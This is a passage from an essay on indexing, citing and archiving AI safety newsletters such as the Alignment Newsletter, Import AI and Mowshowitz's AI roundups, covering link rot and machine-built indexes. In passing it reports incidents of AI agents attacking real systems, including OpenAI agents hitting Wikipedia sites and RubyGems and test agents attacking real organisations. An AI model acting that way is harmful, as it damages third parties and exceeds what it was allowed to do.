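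Shah recommended three uses besides reading the weekly changes. Someone starting a literature review could go to the relevant categories and use the summaries to decide which papers to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion first. Someone interested in an idea could search for related words to find other writing on it. He thought this last use worked best for ideas from blogs and forums, since Google Scholar was better for academic ones. He used the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper. But he expected other people to get less out of it, because he had chosen the categories and had read far more than most researchers.

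He acknowledged that the spreadsheet had no content from before 2018 and that some entries were only links, since he had realised within four trial issues that he couldn't summarise everything he found. He also said it was weak on agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, because he found that work hard to understand.

Shah decided at the start to avoid strong public criticism of any particular piece of research, and he kept such criticism for a private version that only his colleagues at CHAI saw. Someone who searches the public opinions for work he thought poor will therefore find very little, and can't take the lack of criticism as approval.

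### What the spreadsheet cost

By April 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours, of which Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, the other contributor, did two to five. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2019) estimated that once the summaries were ready, it took about half an hour to turn them into an issue, have it proofread, fix the typos and update the database. At one issue a week, that is 26 hours a year, or about a thirtieth of Shah's 700 to 800 hours in the first year. Nearly all of his time must therefore have gone into finding, reading and summarising papers rather than maintaining the index.

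An author who fills in the fields while writing can produce an index with very little extra work. Anyone who indexes a newsletter afterwards has to read each issue, separate the items and find the sources again. Mowshowitz or Clark could index their own newsletters with much less effort than any of their readers, though they would have to change how they write.

Coverage took the most work. By August 2019 Shah had over 100 articles that he probably wanted to send out but hadn't got round to. He looked for people who would write at least 20 summaries each, including four in the first month, so that training them would be worth his time. He also hoped more writers would bring in more points of view. He thought he had become worse at reading other people's posts from their perspective instead of his own.

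If the eight summarisers CHAI counted a month later had each written 20 summaries, they would have produced 160, enough to clear the backlog and cover another 60 articles. That is useful work, but at this level of commitment a comprehensive index would soon need new summarisers.

This is roughly what happened, since more than half of the contributors had stopped by April 2021. Shah still counted the experiment as a success, partly because the new writers had been easier to train than he expected. But he would have had to keep recruiting, and he decided against it as the newsletter became more selective. Two years earlier, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* had already been unsure whether Shah was the best person to maintain an open, exhaustive database of safety research as the field grew, though the commenter thought such a database would be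 very valuable.

### Tags, lists and yearly reviews

Simon Willison uses a method that takes less work. He gives each item on his blog its own address, date and time, and adds a few tags for subjects, companies and people. A reader can open Willison's *348 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* and read back from the newest. Many are a single quotation or a link with a paragraph of comment, so a search finds the item itself rather than a long issue containing it.

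Willison doesn't tag his posts consistently. On 7 October 2026 he wrote about rogue OpenAI agents that had edited Wikipedia's test pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its sister sites. He tagged the post "wikimedia" and "accidental-cyberattacks" but not "openai", so someone who looked only under the company's name would miss it. His 5 August post on the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test agents had tried to attack real organisations, has no tag for the institute.

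Tags for people have the same problem. Willison's *12 posts tagged “jack-clark”* run from October 2022 to April 2025, and ten of them are quotations from Clark. They are a handy selection of his remarks, but Willison also named Clark in an August 2026 post without that tag. Readers can use a tag to find some items on a subject, but not to confirm that there are no others.

The opposite approach is to choose a few pieces by hand. Narayanan and Kapoor list 30 entries from AI as Normal Technology under four headings, each with a month and usually a one-line description. They name the authors when it wasn't just the two of them. A newcomer can read the list in a couple of minutes and see which essays they think matter most. But they group the essays by their role in the overall argument, under headings such as "Applications of the framework", so readers can't look up a company or an event. The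 list also leaves out essays they now think are unimportant.

The yearly reviews are useful for information that is hard to piece together from 50 weekly issues. Larks's reviews show what an organisation produced, and *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* shows what a research programme produced. Neither is much help in finding out which week something happened, and neither is meant to cover incidents, laws or company announcements the way Mowshowitz does.

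Shah saw that a yearly review could make up for weaknesses in his own spreadsheet. When a reader asked him for an occasional summary of the most important papers, he suggested finding them in the yearly literature review and then reading his summaries. He thought this would also show readers someone else's view of what mattered, and might lead them to a paper on agent foundations that he hadn't summarised. Someone indexing newsletters could likewise use a review as an independent list to check against, which would reveal missing research even if the indexer and the newsletter's author had both overlooked it.

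### A machine-built index of Astral Codex Ten

Someone has used software to build a wiki from Scott Alexander's posts, with a page for each person, organisation and other subject. The page *A16Z*, on the investment firm, lists the posts that mention the firm, the dates of the first and last, the relevant passages and the names that often appear with it. The passages are good enough to show whether a post is worth opening. Doing this by hand for hundreds of names would take a long time.

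A human indexer would probably notice mistakes like these. A16Z and Andreessen Horowitz are the same firm but have separate pages, so the first date on either page may not be the first time Alexander mentioned it. The count is also unreliable, since the A16Z page lists eight mentions in eight posts, but Alexander uses the short name three times in one of the passages on that page. The software seems to have counted posts and labelled them as mentions.

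Another part of the wiki, *Organizations*, describes the !Kung San, a people of southern Africa, as a "recurring organization", although they appear in only one post. This mistake is easy to spot and does little harm. A more serious problem is on *People*, where one of three short quotations given as context for the philosopher Will MacAskill is that he "is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". The entry doesn't indicate whether Alexander was joking, quoting someone or using the sentence as an example. The passages on a16z also include part of a comic lecture in which he uses the Book of Revelation to identify the firm's co-founder as the leader of the evil side.

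Extracts can also drop hedges. Alexander introduced his item on the House of Lords testimony with the word "Claim". The full passage on the wiki includes that word, but the short extract at the top of the page starts after it. Someone who reads only the extract sees a plain statement and can't tell that Alexander was passing on something he had read.

### A design for a weekly roundup

An index of AI safety news needs some fields that Shah's didn't. One date is enough for a paper, but an event needs at least two, one for when it happened and one for when the newsletter reported it, which can be months later. In September 2026, for example, Willison wrote about a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages. The index also needs a field for later corrections.

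Willison's "Open letters about AI development", from 2 August 2026, is a good test because it is a small roundup. He wrote it as a section of a newsletter for his sponsors, and it covers three documents. More than 200 companies signed a letter dated 24 July in support of open-weight models. Anthropic, which hadn't signed, published its own position three days later. On 28 July employees of several AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI development. The post needs three rows, and this is the row for the last document:

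| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| Event date | 28 July 2026 |
| Report date | 2 August 2026 |
| Place in the post | Last of three documents |
| Subject | Pace of AI development; government policy |
| Organisations | OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, where some of the signatories work; the US government, which they addressed |
| Primary source | The statement itself |
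| Reported fact | 1,324 employees had signed |
| Author's comment | Recent examples of AI systems doing AI work help explain why people take the risk more seriously |
| Later correction | None recorded; Clark gives about 1,337 signatures |

The last row of the table shows why the field shouldn't be a simple yes or no. Clark reproduced what is evidently the same statement in Import AI, with a slightly higher number of signatories. More people had probably signed by the time he copied it, in which case both counts were correct when they were recorded. The row for the open-weights letter needs a similar note, because Willison describes OpenAI as a later signer. An index would be wrong to date OpenAI's signature to 24 July, the date of the letter.

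Willison also names Clark among the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. A row for the Import AI version should mention that, ideally in an extra field for the author's connection to the story.

### How many hours it would take

The number of hours depends mostly on what counts as an item. The earlier comparison of one week's newsletters found seven headings about safety in AI #193, or 11 including borderline ones. But Mowshowitz often puts several items under one heading. In AI #46, he covered six subjects under regulation alone.

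The estimates below assume 52 issues a year and 15 minutes a row. Ten of those minutes are for finding the primary source, confirming the dates and filling in the fields, and the other five are for checking about six weeks later whether anything has changed. The 15 minutes is a guess, because nobody has timed this work.

| Items in a typical issue | Rows a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7, one for each safety heading | 364 | 91 |
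| 11, including the borderline headings | 572 | 143 |
| 33, if each of the 11 headings has three items | 1,716 | 429 |

Reading each issue would add about 26 hours at half an hour a week. The figures of seven and 11 come from a single issue, covering a week Mowshowitz thought was relatively quiet, so a normal year would probably take longer. The three items per heading are also an assumption. Mowshowitz's separate posts and the other newsletters would add more time.

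Even the highest estimate is well below Shah's 700 to 800 hours, because an indexer doesn't have to understand and summarise every paper. The lowest estimate is about two hours a week, including reading, which one person could manage. Covering the 197 issues published by early December 2026 at seven items each would take another 345 hours. It would be sensible to start with current issues and add older ones only when a research question requires them, since an index that stops after three months of backfilling is of little use.

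The nearly fivefold range also makes the rule for what gets a row more important than speed. A workable rule is one row for each event that has a primary source and concerns serious harm from AI or a way to prevent it, with comments on an event added to its existing row. This would leave out many of the social media arguments that Mowshowitz quotes, which give his issues much of their value as a record of opinion, so someone studying the debate would need a different index.

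### Using language models to do the indexing

A language model can read an issue and draft the rows in a few minutes. The EA Forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built this way. The writer had found no clear way to search for relevant papers, and so used Claude, Anthropic's model, to turn each paper into a short entry. The entries are meant to be short enough that an AI given a particular problem can go through all of them and pick out the papers worth reading.

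This is a good use for a model because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few minutes of the reader's time on a paper. A mistake does more harm when people rely on the index entry and never open the source. Three kinds of mistake would do the most damage in a newsletter index.

A model summarizing newsletters can merge separate events. Willison's post on open letters covers three documents from five days, two of them signed by large numbers of companies or people. A careless summary could easily list Anthropic as a signatory of the open-weights letter, when Willison mentioned the company because it hadn't signed. Summaries of the attack on Hugging Face carry the same risk on a larger scale, because similar incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute came to light within weeks. Asking the model for one row per event, with the sentence it relied on, makes these mistakes easier to see.

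An index can misdate events because software easily finds the date of a post, while the date of the event may be only a phrase such as "last week" in the middle of a paragraph. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of 14,271 documents that includes Import AI and the Alignment Newsletter, has a field for the publication date but none for the date of an event. That is reasonable for research papers, but a model that used the publication date for news would wrongly put the RubyGems attack in September. When the event's date is unclear, leaving it blank is much better than copying the post's date.

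The same dataset may have lost the distinction between a paper's findings and the newsletter's comments on them. O'Connell's program had separate fields for the newsletter's opinions and summarisers, but neither is among the 26 fields in the dataset's general description. Some sources may have extra fields. If the opinions went into the main text, a model searching it could easily present Shah's view of a paper as one of the paper's results.

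An accurate summary can also omit what a researcher needs to know. In one web bibliography, the AI-generated abstract for Shah's *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* (2021) describes the newsletter as having "high open rates and click-through rates". Shah had reported that both rates had fallen, with the share of subscribers who clicked on a link dropping from 10–15% to 4%. The new rates may still have been high for a mailing list, and he wasn't worried about them. But a researcher looking for signs that readers were losing interest would skip the post after reading that abstract.

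The bibliography does at least label the abstract as AI-generated. AGORA, a dataset of documents on AI governance, goes further. ETO's *Documentation* for it describes a field that records whether any summary or tag includes machine output that no person has yet reviewed, so users can leave those entries out. The alignment dataset once had a similar safeguard. Its maintainers used a model to find relevant papers and kept those with a confidence score above 75%, but they marked each one as unlabelled until someone had checked that it was about alignment. They included the full text only for papers that passed this check.

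Asking a chatbot about the archive, as Mowshowitz does with Zvi Archivist, is quicker than building an index but can't fully replace one. The chatbot may find the issue where he discussed a particular law, but it is much less suited to listing every incident in a year, because the user can't see which ones it missed. With an index, anyone can sort the rows by date, notice that March is empty and go back to the March issues.

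Checking a random sample of rows is enough to find out how far to trust a machine-built index. Comparing 60 rows with the newsletter and the primary source would take about ten hours, at ten minutes a row. If none has a wrong event date, the true error rate is probably below 5%, at 95% confidence. If six have wrong dates, the rate could be from about 4% to 20%, and a person should check every date before using the index for a chronology. Wrong dates, merged events and misattributed comments are worth counting separately, since an index with bad dates may still be fine for finding what Mowshowitz wrote about a company.

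Checking the sample won't find items that the model left out, because they have no rows. To find those, someone has to index a few issues by hand without looking at the model's version, then compare the two. If the hand-made list has 30 items and the model found 24 of them, the model is missing about a fifth, so a search of the index that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the newsletters didn't report something.

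## Citing and preserving an issue

An index row or a footnote is useful only while someone can check it. Four things can be lost: the issue, the pages it links to, the posts and images it reproduces, and the wording its first readers saw. The issue is probably the safest, because its author has a reason to keep it online and often publishes it in several places. The linked pages belong to many other people, who may delete or rewrite them.

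### Link rot and content drift

Link rot occurs when web links stop working because the page has moved or disappeared. Content drift occurs when the text of a page changes but its address stays the same. Link rot usually produces an error message, but a page that has drifted looks normal, so a reader may not realise that it once said something else.

The best-known measurement of link rot is *When Online Content Disappears*, a 2024 Pew Research Center study. It sampled just under a million pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, had collected between 2013 and 2023. By October 2023, a quarter of these pages were gone, including 38% of those from 2013, about a fifth of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. Nearly two-thirds of the missing pages were on websites that otherwise still worked.

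The Pew researchers counted a page as gone only if opening it produced one of nine error codes. For missing pages, many websites instead send visitors to the homepage or show a "not found" page that software registers as a success. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) measured how many dead links this hides, using 4,795 web addresses cited in ExpertQA, a collection of AI-written answers checked by experts, with evidence saved in 2023. In October 2026, error codes showed that 11.8% of the addresses were dead, close to the 11% that Pew found for reference links on Wikipedia. The figure rose to 16.0% when Zhang included substitute pages that loaded normally. The language model used to identify these pages tended to label too many pages unusable, so 16.0% may be slightly high.

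Estimates of content drift vary much more, because researchers define it differently. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites an earlier study in which more than 75% of the web pages cited in scholarly work had changed since the citation. Zhang checked whether pages still supported the claims they were cited for, and found that only 5.8% of those that loaded properly and had supported the claim in 2023 no longer did. Both figures can be right, because a page can change a lot and still contain the cited sentence.

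Studies also distinguish rot from drift differently. When a homepage or parked domain has replaced the cited page, *SemLink* (2026) classifies the link as drift, while Zhang counts it as dead. Zhang's choice suits newsletters better, because the cited page is gone either way.

### Links to posts on X

These rates are a reasonable guide to a newsletter's links to articles and blogs, and Zhang's sources are about as old as those in AI #1. Posts on X, formerly Twitter, need separate treatment. Pew followed nearly 5 million tweets posted from 8 March to 27 April 2023, a period that began less than three weeks after AI #1. By 15 June, 18% were no longer publicly visible.

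That rate is probably too high for the tweets in Mowshowitz's issues over a similar period. About 10% of tweets disappeared within a week, often before a weekly newsletter could have linked to them. Of the roughly 90 in every 100 that lasted a week, eight disappeared later, so a week-old tweet had about a 9% chance of disappearing. The missing tweets also tended to come from newer accounts with few followers, and more than 40% of tweets in Turkish or Arabic vanished, whereas Mowshowitz mostly quotes established people writing in English.

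But Pew stopped tracking the tweets after about three months, and a record has to last for years. Of the tweets that disappeared, 60% did so because the whole account was private, suspended or deleted. If someone Mowshowitz quotes every week closes an account, links in dozens of issues could break on the same day. Neither study gives a rate for tweets after three years, and multiplying the three-month figure would be misleading because most losses came early.

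A working link may also show less than Mowshowitz saw. Archive Team, a volunteer group that saves endangered websites, records that X began requiring a login to view tweets on 30 June 2023. Five days later, X let logged-out visitors view single tweets again, but not threads or account feeds. A reader without an account may therefore see the first tweet of a thread and miss the argument the newsletter cited.

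Web archives only partly solve this problem. WS-DL's *The Curious Case of Twitter's Server-Side UI* (2024) explains that X has loaded tweets separately from the rest of the page since a redesign in 2020, so an archive has to make several requests to save one page. *Replaying Archived Twitter* (2021) describes problems displaying saved social media posts at three archiving services, including the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Archive-It, a web-archiving service, warns that its recent captures of X feeds may lack the latest tweets. It is therefore worth opening an archived tweet before relying on it.

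### A third-party copy of AI #1

The writer Gwern Branwen keeps a copy of *AI #1* on his website, so the text no longer depends on Mowshowitz or his publishing platforms. It reproduces the WordPress crosspost, including the readers' comments. Some of the automatic notices under the post come from articles dated April 2023, so the copy was made at least several weeks after the issue was published and can't be used to confirm exactly what the first readers saw.

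Mowshowitz describes one of Sydney's conversations as a request for a translation from Russian. A reader points out in the comments that the user had asked for a translation into Ukrainian, but the copied text still has the mistake. Someone who saved the post without its comments would have no indication of the error.

Another reader noticed that the table of contents on the WordPress page linked to the Substack version. If Substack closed, the WordPress text would survive but those links would break.

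Saving only the words of AI #1 would lose much of its evidence, since Mowshowitz often introduces a tweet or screenshot and then comments on it. Text extracted from Gwern's copy has only the word "Image" in six places, and elsewhere sentences introduce something that is missing. The last section, on what would make things look safe, consists of the words "Here is one answer", presumably followed in the original by a picture or an embedded tweet.

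AI #1 also preserves a long LessWrong comment in which Gwern tried to explain Sydney's behaviour. If the comment disappeared, Mowshowitz's quotation would still show the argument in detail. Two passages are marked "EDIT", so Gwern had already revised the comment before Mowshowitz copied it, and the copy records only that version.

The quotation is less reliable for exact wording because Mowshowitz has a habit of editing quotations without marking the changes. Near the end of AI #1, for example, Mowshowitz quotes part of Gwern's comment again and joins two passages without an ellipsis. The longer quotation earlier in the issue includes a paragraph between those passages about how little time Microsoft had.

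### How to test the links in AI #1

The outgoing links in AI #1 are still untested. One person could check a sample of 30 in an hour or two.

1. List every outgoing link in the Substack version, including the sources of embedded tweets. Leave out the contents list and Mowshowitz's links to his own posts, then choose 30 at random.
2. Before opening each link, write down what Mowshowitz cites it for. Otherwise it is easy to accept any page on roughly the right subject.
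3. Open the links by hand in an ordinary browser, and try those to X both with and without an account. Automatic checkers are unreliable here. About a quarter of the cited sources in Zhang's study blocked a simple download program, although many blocked pages in the wider study opened in a browser.
4. Put each link into one of four groups: the cited content is there, the page has changed and no longer supports the claim, the page is gone, or a login or paywall makes it impossible to tell.
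5. Try the missing pages again a week later. In Pew's sample, 6% of tweets disappeared and then came back.
6. Look for the pages that are still missing in the Wayback Machine, and open the capture closest to February 2023.

The third step matters most for measuring drift. When Zhang treated every page that loaded as the cited page, the apparent drift rate was 21.9% instead of 5.8%. Most of the extra cases were security checks, error pages and half-loaded pages that had never contained the claim.

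If AI #1's links had failed at Zhang's rate of 16%, about five of the 30 would be gone. But the sample is too small for a precise estimate. If 24 of the 30 still led to the cited content, the true share for the whole issue could be from about 61% to 92%, at 95% confidence. The sample would also provide very little information about X on its own, since it might include only ten or fifteen tweets. It would still be enough to tell whether most of the sources survive, and testing a few later issues the same way would show whether AI #1 is typical.

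### What protects the record

Mowshowitz's crossposts on WordPress and LessWrong protect his text if Substack fails, but he could edit or remove all three versions. He has promised to keep the WordPress version only "for now". He can't recall emails he has already sent, but their images usually load from a server each time someone opens them, so a subscriber who wants a lasting copy needs to save the images along with the email.

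Zvi Mowshowitz's reprint terms make it easier to keep independent copies. Anyone may republish his posts online if they clearly name him as the author and link to the original. Websites that normally pay guest authors must pay him their usual rate, and companies that train AI on his posts must pay him in line with their other deals. A university library could therefore put his whole archive online without negotiating. However, his permission can cover only his own writing, and much of each issue consists of other people's tweets and articles.

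Import AI also appears in two places, Clark's Substack and his own site. Anyone backing up the newsletter has to save each issue separately, because saving the Substack archive page is not enough. A copy of that page from September 2025 has only the titles and subtitles of the latest 12 issues, 417 to 428, followed by a notice that the site needs JavaScript.

The Internet Archive has the largest collection of independent copies. Its *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) checked the 5.4 million addresses that Pew had tested. It found that 26% were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies of most of these (16% of the total), so only about one page in ten had vanished completely. Another 18% were still online but had no copy in the Wayback Machine. Recent years look better than they should because the Archive had taken in data from Common Crawl, which was also the source of many of Pew's pages. The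 study also relied on error codes and didn't check whether the pages still had the right content.

New restrictions make the Internet Archive less likely to have a copy of a recent news story. Fortune (2026) reported in April that 241 sites were blocking the Archive's crawler, the program that collects pages, because publishers feared that AI companies would use the copies as free training data. *The New York Times* gave that reason in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. *The Guardian* allows the crawler but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). By June, Techdirt was citing a count of more than 340 U.S. local news sites that limited the Archive's access.

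These restrictions mainly threaten the sources that the newsletters cite. When Mowshowitz discussed the *Times* reporter's conversation with Sydney in AI #1, he could link to an archived version. A writer who cites a *Times* article now may find that the Wayback Machine has no copy, and a quotation in a newsletter could be the only part of it that non-subscribers can read.

A search in the Wayback Machine can fail even when a copy exists. Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) explains that the site's defences against automated traffic sometimes block real people with error 429, "too many requests". Someone who gets this message should try again later before recording the page as lost.

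### A citation procedure

These steps are for a single item, and take about five minutes once the primary source is open.

1. Cite the primary source for what happened or what someone said, and the newsletter issue for how its author received it.
2. Record the issue's author, number, title and date, the heading above the item, the section link, the version used and the date read.
3. Copy the exact sentence that supports the claim into the research notes.
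4. Save the issue as a PDF or a complete web page, and check that the images and comments are in the file. Save the primary source too, since it is more likely to disappear.
5. Ask the Wayback Machine's Save Page Now service to copy both pages, then open the copies to make sure they worked.
6. Give the live address and the archived one in the citation. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* describes this method under the name "Robust Links".

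A complete citation for Gwern's theory about Sydney could look like this. The reading date is invented, and web addresses would go where the entries mention links.

The primary source is Gwern Branwen's comment on Evhub's collection of Bing examples (LessWrong, February 2023; live link; archived link; read 7 December 2026). "AI #1: Sydney and Bing", by Zvi Mowshowitz, documents its reception under "How Did We Get This Outcome?" (*Don't Worry About the Vase*, February 2023; section link; archived link; Substack version read 7 December 2026; PDF with images and comments saved the same day).

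The first entry supports a statement that Gwern thought Microsoft had rushed out a version of GPT-4 without the training on human ratings that ChatGPT had received. The second supports a statement that Mowshowitz considered this the most likely explanation, since he put "the bulk of the probability" on it. A claim about how Microsoft built Sydney would need a third citation, to an account by Microsoft or OpenAI.
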